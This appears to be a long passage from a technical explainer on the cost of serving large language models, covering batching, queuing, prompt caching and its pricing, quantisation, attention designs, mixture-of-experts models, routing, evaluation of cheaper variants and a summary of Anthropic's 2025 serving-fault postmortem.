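| 100 | 185 | $0.24 |
| 125 | 62 | $0.57 |

The formula still gives costs that are somewhat too low, because it ignores the time it takes to move data between chips. Erdil's full model gives 37 cents at 99 tokens per second. Even so, extra speed adds little to the cost at first and becomes very expensive as the time left for reading caches approaches zero.

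In production, measuring how long passes take is better than calculating it. Agrawal and colleagues do a one-time test of passes with different numbers of tokens, then set the token budget to the largest number that stays within the time limit. The server can use any time left over to process prompts. *Taming Request Imbalance* (2026) describes a scheduler that uses the difference between the time a decode pass takes and the time the promised speed allows.

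Companies now offer different points on this curve at different prices. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which delivers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the price. It replaced an earlier paid option called Priority Processing. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, the commentator mlechner says such tiers run the same model with smaller batches and higher priority.

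A doubled price covers the extra cost at some starting speeds but not at others. In the table, a 2.5-fold speedup from 28 to 70 tokens per second raises the cost by 57%, while the same speedup from 50 to 125 multiplies it by five. OpenAI's announcement gives no batch sizes, and better-connected chips or speculative decoding could account for part of the speedup, so the price is weak evidence of what Fast mode costs to serve.

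### Why patient work is cheaper

Users who can wait save the operator money even before decode begins. Zhong and colleagues treat prefill as a queue in which prompts of equal length arrive at random and the chips read them one at a time. If reading a prompt takes D seconds and R prompts arrive per second, then

**average time to first token = D + R × D² ÷ (2 × (1 − R × D))**

R × D is the share of time the chips are busy. With prompts that take 0.2 seconds to read, the average time to first token is 0.3 seconds when the chips are busy half the time, 1.1 seconds at 90% and about 10 seconds at 99%. The operator pays for 0.4 seconds of chip time per prompt at 50%, counting the idle half, and barely more than 0.2 at 99%, so accepting the ten-second average wait cuts the prefill cost nearly in half.

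OpenAI and Google go much further with batch services that return answers within 24 hours. With that much time, an operator can hold requests until a large batch is ready, run them at the slower speeds in the table and move them to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. Providers can pass on part of the saving as a discount. Zhong and colleagues suggest that, for such work, shared chips with chunked prompts may be better than their own design, because chunks can fill every pass until the arithmetic units are fully used.

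### How batching goes wrong

A service can become overloaded with little warning. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, delays rose slowly with the request rate and then suddenly shot up, because the queue keeps growing while requests arrive faster than the chips complete them. A long wait for the first token, while answers already in progress continue at normal speed, usually means that requests are queuing for a slot or for prefill.

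Memory can also run out in the middle of an answer, since the scheduler admits requests without knowing how long their answers will be. vLLM then evicts the requests that arrived most recently. It either copies their caches to CPU memory or deletes the caches and recomputes them later, treating the prompt and the partial answer as one new prompt. Users see the answer stop and resume, and the chips stay busy but finish fewer answers. The operator can leave room for the caches to grow by admitting fewer requests at once.

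Agents make eviction more common. These are programs in which a model works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. While a tool runs, the agent's cache takes up memory that another request could use, and a longer history takes up more. In the example with eight H100s, an agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs as much cache memory as 50 ordinary requests, so only 34 such agents fit.

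But if the scheduler evicts the cache, the agent has to queue again when the tool finishes. *Continuum* (2025) shows that this delay recurs at every turn, even when a copy of the cache survives outside the chip. It keeps each cache for a limited time, which the scheduler sets by weighing the expected saving against the memory the cache occupies. *RR-Evict* (2026) instead removes part of the cache from many idle agents, so more of them keep at least the beginning of their history. It doesn't need to predict how long a tool will run.

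When demand exceeds capacity for long, the operator has to turn requests away, and doing so too late wastes work. If prefill and decode run on separate chips, a request may finish prefill when every decode machine is full. Qin and colleagues tried checking the decode load before starting prefill, but this made the load swing back and forth. The scheduler admitted too many requests while the decode machines looked free. By the time these requests reached decode, the scheduler was refusing new ones and leaving the prefill machines idle.

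Predicting the decode load a short time ahead reduced the swings. In a test that replayed the Kimi requests at twice their real speed, the system rejected 4,183 requests under the original policy, 3,771 with early checks, and 3,589 with early checks and prediction. Better admission rules let it serve more requests, but it still had too few chips to serve them all.

Batching can also change what a model writes. The same prompt may produce different answers at busy and quiet times, even with random sampling switched off. The main conclusion of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), quoted by Willison (2025), is that answers vary because the load on the service, and with it the batch size, varies. Many GPU programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Because computers round the result of each addition, a different order can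 give a slightly different total, which can change which of two likely tokens the model picks.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. When the code kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 produced the same answer. In another of the post's tests, a job that took 26 seconds on standard vLLM took 42 seconds with the fixed order, which would raise its cost by about 60%.

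## Reusing work on prompts already read

Full batches lower the cost of decoding, which can leave prefill as the larger share of the total. Much of that prefill is repeated work. A chat service puts the same instructions at the start of every conversation, and it sends all the earlier messages again with each new one because the model retains nothing between requests. Prompt caching stores the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse it.

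### How a cached prompt saves work

When a 10,000-token request begins with the same 9,000 tokens as an earlier one, the server first checks for a match. Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, *Prompt caching*, explains that the server computes a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the whole prompt up to a marked point and compares it with stored hashes. If none match, it moves back through the prompt one message or document at a time, for up to 20 positions. Once it finds a match, it loads the KV cache of the 9,000 matching tokens, runs prefill on the other 1,000 and starts writing the answer. It also stores the cache of the longer prompt for next time. A new entry becomes available only when the first answer begins, so ten identical requests that arrive at the same moment all need a full prefill.

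Loading a cache is much quicker than computing it. For the 70-billion-weight model in the worked example, prefill takes 71 microseconds of an H100's time per token, and the resulting cache takes up 164 kilobytes per token. Copying that from the server's main memory at an assumed 50 gigabytes per second takes about 3 microseconds. The saving applies only to prefill, since decode still has to read the whole cache.

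The match has to start at the first token, and it ends at the first difference. Attention mixes information from all earlier tokens into each later one, so a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If the date at the top of a prompt changes, the chip has to recompute the keys and values for all the text below it, even though that text is the same. A change in the last line requires almost no recomputation. Developers therefore put tool definitions and fixed instructions first and the user's question last.

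### Where operators keep caches

A cache in chip memory is available immediately, but the space it occupies is expensive. At $2 an hour for an 80-gigabyte H100, holding a million tokens of the example model's cache costs about $4.10 an hour, if the chip's full price is assigned to its memory. Recomputing those tokens costs 4 cents, so after about 35 seconds of idleness, a new prefill would have been cheaper. The break-even time is longer for long prompts, which need more attention arithmetic per token, but this tradeoff explains why operators move idle caches to main memory or disk.

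Providers differ in where they store caches and how long they keep them. Anthropic holds them only in memory, for five minutes from the start of the last request that used them, or for an hour at a higher price. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says that caches for some of the OpenAI models the company hosts can be kept for up to 24 hours, by moving them to storage beside the GPU when memory is full. DeepSeek stores caches on disk.

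A stored cache helps only if the next request reaches a machine that can load it. OpenAI considers cache availability, load and context length when it distributes requests within a cluster. According to a post on its developer forum, *Understanding "prompt_cache_keys" in query efficiency*, the router picks a server by hashing roughly the first 256 tokens and an optional key, and sends requests elsewhere if that server is busy.

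Routing can affect how much of a prompt is reused from the cache. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) analyzed 121 million model calls at Microsoft. In a research agent's sessions, 89% of the context came from the cache when consecutive calls to a model went to the same deployment (one running copy of the service), compared with 29% when the next call went to another deployment in the same region. Routing may not explain the whole gap, because calls may change deployment for reasons that also affect the cache, such as a long pause.

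The developers of vLLM (2026) tested this choice on replayed coding sessions. The several ways they tried of evening out the load all did worse than returning each session to the chips that had last served it. Every machine could fetch caches from a shared pool, but the fetched caches took up chip memory and left room for fewer requests.

### An agent task of 30 requests

Agents have made this repetition a leading cost. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the model's answer ends. The agent software then adds the tool's result to the history and sends the whole history back as a new request. OpenAI gives the example of a task with 30 model requests.

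Suppose the first of the 30 has 20,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000. The last has 78,000, and together they contain 1.47 million input tokens, of which only 78,000 are new. At $2 per million fresh tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones, the input costs:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 1,470,000 | $2.00 | $2.94 |
| With caching: new tokens | 78,000 | $2.00 | $0.16 |
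| With caching: cached tokens | 1,392,000 | $0.10 | $0.14 |

Caching cuts the total from $2.94 to about $0.30. If the provider charges 1.25 times the input price for tokens it stores, as Anthropic does for its five-minute cache, the total rises to $0.33.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear rather than quadratic. This is true of prefill, but the bill still grows somewhat faster than linearly. If the task took 60 requests instead of 30, the charge for new tokens would rise from 16 to 28 cents, and the charge for cached tokens would more than triple, from 14 to 46 cents.

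Real coding agents repeat even more of their input than this example does. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median request read 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214 output tokens. In AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays coding sessions, the median input is 142,000 tokens and the median output is 444.

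With traffic like that, the cost per token depends almost entirely on whether the token count includes cached tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* puts the cost on a GB300 rack at $0.008 per million total tokens, at 103 tokens per second per user. At the median proportions, that equals about $2.57 per million written tokens.

### Hit rates and what they are worth

The hit rate is the share of input tokens that come from the cache, and it varies a lot with the type of work. Arya and colleagues found 80% for Microsoft's research agent, about 50% for its coding agent and 27% for ordinary enterprise chat. DeepSeek's rate in February 2025 was 56.3% across its website, app and paid interface, as reproduced in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

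Even at that middling rate, caching cut DeepSeek's total cost for the day by about 35%, assuming for simplicity that cached tokens needed no prefill work. If its chips had processed all 608 billion input tokens, prefill would have needed about 218 machines instead of 95.5, and the service would have cost about $134,000 instead of $87,072.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the blogger Max Woolf (2026) puts cache reads at 96–99% of total token expenditure for coding agents. He shows no calculation, and the range looks like a share of tokens rather than of money. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, the cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens, but cache reads made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices. New input accounted for 29.2% and output for 11.2%.

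The difference affects how much a price cut saves. Woolf estimates that a 75% cut in the price of cache reads makes a model 70–75% cheaper to use, but for the Claude sessions in *TraceLab*, Anthropic's cut between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would lower the bill by about 44%.

### Cache-read prices in 2026

In the first half of 2026, both companies typically charged a tenth of the input price for cached tokens. Between June and November, they cut input prices on several models, and on some they cut cache-read prices further. The table combines Woolf's timeline with Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

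| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cache reads, per million tokens | Cache reads as a share of input price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1.00 | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | $5 | $0.50 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.20 | 10% |
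| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | 5% |

The input for the 30-request task would have cost $1.09 on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, 43 cents on GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and 30 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The drop from 43 to 30 cents came entirely from cheaper cache reads.

The cuts were not universal. OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra launched in September with cache reads at $1.00, still a tenth of its input price. DeepSeek was already charging 2% of the input price for cache reads on its V4 Flash model in April. Designs that shrink the KV cache make it cheaper to store and load, which may explain part of the fall in these list prices.

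### Eviction and the cost of storage

Servers evict the most caches when demand peaks, so they repeat the most prefill when their chips are busiest. Arya and colleagues replayed the busiest hour of the research agent's traffic with a tenth of the memory needed to avoid eviction. When the server evicted whichever session had gone unused the longest, it had to recompute the context for 63% of calls. A policy given the exact return time of each session reduced this to 31%. Keeping a compressed 4-bit copy of each evicted cache, instead of deleting it, lowered the figure to 13.6%.

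*CacheWise* (2026) uses information about the tool an agent is running to better predict how soon the agent's cache will be needed. On real coding sessions, these predictions and a scheduler that favored requests with caches still in memory together reduced evictions by a factor of up to 2 to 2.6.

Requests triggered by users miss the cache more often than those triggered by tool results, because people stop to read and think. Zhu and colleagues found a hit rate of 84.4% for user-triggered requests and 97.5% for tool-triggered ones. Misses began to appear after five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every request missed. Since agents add so little new text, even a few misses create a lot of extra work. Despite the overall hit rate of 95.7%, the providers ran prefill on 5.3 times as many tokens as were new. Keeping every cache through the users' pauses would have cut the bill by at most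 12.8% at list prices.

Part of that extra prefill appears to be deliberate. With Claude and GPT-5.5, the model's own answer was usually treated as uncached input on the next request, although decode had already computed its keys and values. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the providers discard these keys and values to avoid sending them from decode machines back to shared storage.

Arya and colleagues estimate that keeping the caches of all live research sessions would take 502 terabytes at the busiest moment, the memory of about 6,300 H100s. The model was working on a session for only 5.6% of the time its cache was in storage. Deleting caches left idle for an hour would reduce the peak to 141 terabytes, but would raise the share of calls that recompute their context only from 4.07% to 4.53%. The estimates in terabytes assume an older model's cache of 328 kilobytes per token. With DeepSeek-V3's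 70 kilobytes, they would be about a fifth as large.

Anthropic passes some of the storage cost on to customers by charging 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. On Opus 5.5, the five-minute cache pays for itself the first time a customer reuses the prompt, and the one-hour cache the second time.

### Prompts that change needlessly

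Customers often break their own caches. Martin's Anthropic guide, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (2026), lists common causes, including a timestamp in the instructions, tool definitions that change order and a new reasoning setting mid-conversation. Some programming languages, such as Go and Swift, can reorder the fields of a tool call each time they write it out, so prompts with the same meaning no longer match.

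In the 30-request task, one cache miss on the final request would add 14 cents to a 30-cent bill. A timestamp at the top of every prompt would bring the cost back to $2.94, or to $3.68 if the provider also charged for storing prompts that are never reused.

OpenAI designed its agent software to avoid this. The software adds messages, tool results and updates only at the end of the history. It lists tools in a fixed order and keeps settings such as approval rules out of the tool definitions. Bolin explains that when a user switches to a different folder, Codex appends a message about the new folder and leaves the old one in the history. Even so, an early version listed tools from outside suppliers in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses until the team noticed.

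Breaking the cache is sometimes worthwhile. When a history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which the next request has to process from scratch. Martin recommends changing the model or reasoning setting at that point, since the cache is already lost.

In reported tests, caching greatly reduced what customers pay. In one of Martin's tests, on a customer-service benchmark, about 93% of the prompt could come from the cache, and using it lowered the bill by about 73% with no change in the success rate. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports savings of 41–80% on agent tasks across three providers.

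### Leaks between customers

A cache that several customers share could reveal what one of them has sent. Another customer could submit a guess, such as the opening of a confidential contract, and measure how long the first token takes to arrive. An unusually short wait would suggest that somebody had recently sent the same text. The attacker might not need to measure the wait, because providers report cached tokens for billing. A sample response in OpenAI's *API prompt caching* lists 1,920 of 2,006 prompt tokens as cached.

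OpenAI and Anthropic both keep each organization's caches separate, which loses some savings because two companies that send the same public document each need their own prefill. On its own platform, Anthropic also separates caches by workspace within an organization. On Amazon Bedrock it separates them only by organization, so one team could in principle test whether a colleague had sent a particular prompt.

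## Changing the model so that each token needs less work

Full batches and cached prompts lower the cost per token without changing the model. Changes to the model itself can reduce the work each token needs. In the formulas for pass time, they reduce the bytes of weights, the bytes of cache per request or the number of active weights. An operator can make some of these changes to the model it already serves, but others require training a new model.

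| Change | What it reduces | Can an operator apply it to its present model? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Bytes of weights and cache; on some chips, arithmetic time | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Bytes of cache read per pass, attention arithmetic | Yes, after further training |
| Attention with a smaller cache | Bytes of cache stored and read | Usually not |
| Mixture of experts | Active weights | No |
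| Smaller model | Active weights and bytes of weights | No, but it can send easy requests to a small model that already exists |

### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit weights. Quantisation rounds them to 8 or 4 bits, so the chip has fewer bytes to store and read. The usual 4-bit format has only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each with a plus or minus sign. Most weights are small fractions and would round to zero, so the software divides them by a scaling factor before rounding and multiplies by the same factor when it uses them.

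Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.03. Dividing it by a scaling factor of 0.005 gives 6. A weight of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2 and is restored as 0.010, close to its original value. If the same block also contained a weight of 0.3, the scaling factor would have to be 0.05, and the 0.011 would become 0.22 and round to zero. Smaller blocks are more accurate because fewer weights share a scaling factor with an outlier.

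*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) compares the two main 4-bit formats. MXFP4, an open standard, has one scaling factor for every 32 numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 has one for every 16, plus another for the whole matrix. With the 8-bit scaling factors included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5, so an 8-bit format needs 1.8 times as much memory as NVFP4.

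How much this saves depends on what fills the memory. In the earlier example of a dense model with 70 billion weights, NVFP4 would shrink the weights from 70 gigabytes to 39. A single H100 would then have room for about 120 requests instead of 30, and the cost would fall from 44 cents per million tokens to 11. On eight chips with 1,740 requests, the same change would save only 5%, because the caches account for most of the data read from memory. Quantising the caches instead would cut the cost there from 6 cents to about 4, and arithmetic would then become the limit.

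The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to convert 4-bit weights to 8 bits before multiplying. Storing weights in 4 bits therefore reduces the data it reads but doesn't speed up its calculations, so prefill gains almost nothing. Newer Nvidia chips can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly, at two to three times the 8-bit rate, if the intermediate results (activations) are also in 4 bits. DeepSeek stores the experts of its V4 models in 4 bits but keeps the activations in 8. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this combination has the same peak speed as 8-bit arithmetic on existing chips, though future hardware could make it a third more efficient.

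The quickest way to quantise a model is to do it after training, using a small sample of text to choose the scaling factors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reports a loss from NVFP4 of 0.6 points for a mixture of experts with 375 billion weights and 1.1 points for a model with 32 billion. It gives no 4-bit scores for agent tasks, where small errors have the most time to accumulate. The larger loss on the smaller model fits the finding in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* that quantising after training works well for very large models but often works poorly for small ones and for sensitive tasks.

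The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that better scaling narrowed MXFP4's accuracy gap to NVFP4 from 10% to under 1%. In tests on six models, *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, raised MXFP4 accuracy by 1.3%. Mixing the numbers within each block to spread out the outliers raised MXFP4 accuracy by 1.2% but lowered NVFP4 accuracy by 0.45%. Using 6 bits for activations gained 1.7%, and using 6 bits for weights as well gained another 1.3%. An operator therefore has to test the exact combination it plans to serve, because results for "4-bit" in general are a poor guide to how that combination will perform.

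If rounding after training loses too much accuracy, the developer can train the model to tolerate it, either by simulating the rounding during training or by training the 4-bit copy to reproduce the 16-bit model's outputs. DeepSeek used simulated rounding to store most of the KV cache of V4.1-Flash in 4 bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the cache for the most recent tokens stayed at 8 bits because it was more sensitive to rounding.

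Using fewer bytes doesn't always make a model cheaper to run. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), 4-bit and 8-bit caches gave broadly similar accuracy, but the released 4-bit model uses an 8-bit cache by default because of runtime efficiency and the state of the software.

### Attention that stores or reads less

Each layer of a model has dozens of attention heads, which search the earlier tokens in parallel. In the original design, every head stores its own keys and values, but grouped-query attention lets several heads share them. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the keys and values would take up 1.3 megabytes per token instead of the 164 kilobytes in the earlier example.

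Latent attention goes further by storing one short list of numbers per layer for each token, from which every attention head computes its keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token.

A sliding window limits a layer to the most recent tokens, often a few hundred or fewer, so its cache stops growing. Such a layer can't look up a detail from the start of a long document, so designers combine it with layers or extra attention paths that can. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, mixes two other designs. According to its model card, 69 of its 93 layers use a form of linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary, and the other 24 store a cache that grows with the context.

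DeepSeek has published enough detail to show what these changes add up to:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389 KB | 39 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.36 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB |

The last figure follows from the design. Only four of the model's 40 layers compute and store a cache of the whole context. Of the others, two attend only to a sliding window and the rest reuse one of the four caches. Three of the caches store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes and contains 512 numbers at 4 bits, a 128-number key for searching, and their scaling factors. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 890 bytes per token. Each request also needs a fixed amount of memory for the sliding windows.

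With a cache this small, holding a million tokens in an H100's memory would cost about 2 cents an hour instead of the $4.10 in the earlier example. Prefill is cheaper too, but by a smaller factor, so a cached prompt could sit idle for about 12 minutes, up from 35 seconds, before recomputing it became cheaper than keeping it.

Prefill takes less compute because most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 layers. The model derives the long-range cache for the upper half of its layers from the 20th layer's output, so it uses 8 billion active weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. In the earlier example, prefill cost twice as much as decode, so halving the cost of prefill would save a third of the total.

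*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports better overall performance than V4-Flash with a cache one quarter the size. The newer model also has almost twice as many weights and was trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the smaller cache lowers quality.

#### Sparse attention on an existing model

Most of these designs need a new model, but DeepSeek added sparse attention to one it already had. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores all earlier tokens for each new one, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion.

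Sparse attention reduces how much data the chips read to generate each token. At 128,000 tokens of context, full attention on this design reads about 9 gigabytes of cache per generated token. Sparse attention reads 0.14 gigabytes of cache, plus about 1 gigabyte of indexer keys if each layer keeps 128 one-byte numbers per token of context, which is about an eighth as much in total. The chips still have to store the full cache and the indexer's keys, so no additional requests fit in memory.

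DeepSeek compared the quality of the sparse model with that of its predecessor, using the same post-training for both. The sparse model was not substantially worse on standard benchmarks, and the two received similar ratings from user votes on Chatbot Arena. On AA-LCR, an independent test with long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. Because sparse attention was the only change to the architecture, these results are good evidence that it did little harm.

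A large operator could afford the training. Assuming six operations per active weight per token, and 40% of an H800's rated 16-bit speed, it would take about 147,000 chip-hours, or $300,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes the extra arithmetic for long sequences and another round of post-training. DeepSeek's service cost $87,000 a day in February 2025, and cutting the costs of a service that size by a fifth would save $300,000 in 17 days.

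At very long contexts, the indexer takes up most of the processing time because it still has to score every earlier token. *AttentionIndex* (2026) found that choosing what to read took 53% of the time needed to prefill a million tokens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even though that model merges every four tokens into one entry before scoring them. This merging, along with heavier compression in other layers, explains much of the improvement since V3.2. At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, despite having more active weights.

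### Why a mixture of experts can still be expensive

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but each token uses only 104 billion of them because it goes through just 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, plus two shared ones. A dense model of the same size would need 27 times as much arithmetic.

The operator still has to store every expert. In MXFP4, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fills the memory of 19 H100s and leaves no room for caches. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips cost $38 an hour.

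A modest batch barely reduces the reading per token, because its requests together use most of the experts. By Erdil's formula, 64 requests need 68% of them, so each pass reads about a terabyte, or 16 gigabytes per token written. A dense model with 70 billion weights would read 0.6 gigabytes per token at the same precision and batch size. Kimi K3 does 1.5 times as much arithmetic as the dense model but about 28 times as much reading, and the reading alone costs $2.66 per million tokens. This cost falls as the batch grows, then levels off near 6 cents at about 4,200 requests, where arithmetic becomes the limit. The rule of thumb given earlier would put this point at 8,100, but on an H100 the 4-bit weights halve the reading without speeding up the arithmetic. Caches and communication would add to both costs.

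A popular service can fill such a batch, but a company running the model only for its own staff probably can't. A cost estimate based on average spending per arithmetic operation would therefore be much too low for a lightly used mixture-of-experts model.

Chips must also exchange data fast enough to keep up with their computation. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that, for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H100 working at its full 8-bit speed would therefore need about 320 gigabytes per second. Links inside a machine are faster than that, but a typical network connection between machines provides about 50 gigabytes per second.

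When an operator can fill the batch, newer models of this type offer large savings without an obvious loss of quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, while V3.2 uses 37 billion of 671 billion. The base version of V4-Flash still scores higher on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. Part of that improvement comes from training on 32 trillion tokens, so the cheaper serving came with higher spending on training.

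### Smaller models and routing

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. K2-Horizon used the first method, fine-tuning models as small as 3.7 billion weights on agent sessions generated mainly by Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek used the second for its V4 models. It trained a specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, then had a single student write its own answers and trained it to match the specialists' probabilities on those answers.

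DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, Flash, has 73% fewer active weights than Pro and 82% fewer weights in total. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash is weaker on factual knowledge and on the most difficult agent tasks. Its reasoning results are comparable to Pro's only when it has a larger thinking budget, which offsets part of the saving. If Flash generates twice as many tokens as Pro, the reduction in arithmetic per task shrinks from 73% to 47%, and at nearly four times as many tokens there is no reduction.

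Small models also fail in ways that an average score can hide. *K2-Horizon* reports that they are prone to endless repetition in long outputs, and that one such answer can stall an agent task. The developers added a short training stage for the models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, which removed almost all of the repetition.

An operator that already has both sizes can save money immediately by sending easy requests to the small model. One way is to try the small model first and pass the request on if its answer fails a check:

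**cost per request = cost of the small model + share passed on × cost of the large model**

If the small model costs 27% as much and passes a third of its requests to the large model, the average cost is 60% of what it would be if the large model handled everything. The operator breaks even when the small model passes on 73%. This assumes a cheap and reliable way to check the small model's answers. Programming tasks often come with tests, but nobody has an equivalent for medical advice or an essay. The alternative is to estimate a request's difficulty before running either model. That avoids paying for two answers, but the user gets a worse one whenever the estimate is wrong, and the operator may never find out.

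Routing works poorly in the middle of an agent task, because one model can't use another's KV cache. In the earlier task with 30 requests, the input for the last request costs 1.2 cents on the large model, which has 76,000 of the 78,000 tokens cached. A small model at a quarter of the input price would have to process all 78,000 tokens, which would cost 3.9 cents. Routing makes more sense at the start of a task, or for a self-contained part that can be handed over with a short prompt.

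### Checking that a cheaper version is as good

The usual check is a paired test, in which both versions attempt the same tasks and the operator compares the results task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail cancel out, so the uncertainty depends mainly on how often the versions disagree. For small differences,

**standard error ≈ √(share of tasks on which they disagree ÷ number of tasks)**

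If two models are tested on the same 500 tasks and their results disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends 2.8 points either way. Testing each model on a separate set of 500 tasks, with a success rate of about 70%, would make the interval twice as wide. Even a paired test would need more than 10,000 tasks to measure a difference of 0.6 points, like K2-Horizon's, to within 0.6 points.

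A quicker test compares the models' choices token by token instead of having them complete tasks. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Beam, another open model, on 2.1 million tokens of agent sessions kept out of training. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token about 96.8% of the time. At that rate, they would disagree about seven times in a 214-token answer, the median length for a coding agent. Most of these disagreements probably don't matter, but the test counts a harmless synonym the same as a wrong file name.

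The choice of tasks can matter more than their number. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests an idea from *IndexCache* (2026) for reducing the computation in V3.2's sparse attention. Only some layers run their own indexer, and the rest reuse those indexers' choices. The table gives the change in score, in points, on three long-context tests. An asterisk marks differences too large to put down to chance.

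| Layers with their own indexer | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.6* |
| 1 in 32 | −2.7* | −8.6* | −29.8* |
| 1 in 32, with further training | −1.1 | −6.4* | −5.2* |

The version with one indexer in 32 layers lost only slightly on LongBench but almost 30 points on LongBench v2, which has longer and harder questions. An operator that ran only LongBench might have accepted it. Operators need to test cheaper versions at the lengths and difficulty their customers use, which for agents means complete tasks with dozens of requests. If a change spoils one request in 500 badly enough to ruin the task, about 6% of 30-request tasks will fail because of it.

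A benchmark may miss rare faults. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a test of 500 requests. To be 95% confident that a fault is rarer than that, an operator needs about 3,000 fault-free requests. It therefore makes sense to release a change to a small share of real traffic first and watch for garbled text, broken tool calls and complaints.

### How serving changes lowered Claude's quality

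*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In one, the system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context on August 5. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased this to 16% at the worst point, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users kept getting worse answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

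A faulty setting on Google TPUs, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The remaining fault came from an efficiency measure. Before choosing the next token, the server narrows the list to the most likely candidates. Sorting the whole vocabulary across many chips takes time, so Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, a compiler bug made this method drop the most likely token. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. A workaround had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

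Users noticed the faults before Anthropic found them through testing. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules kept engineers from looking at most of the conversations that had gone wrong, and users' reports were inconsistent because each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and now runs them continuously on its production systems. It says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

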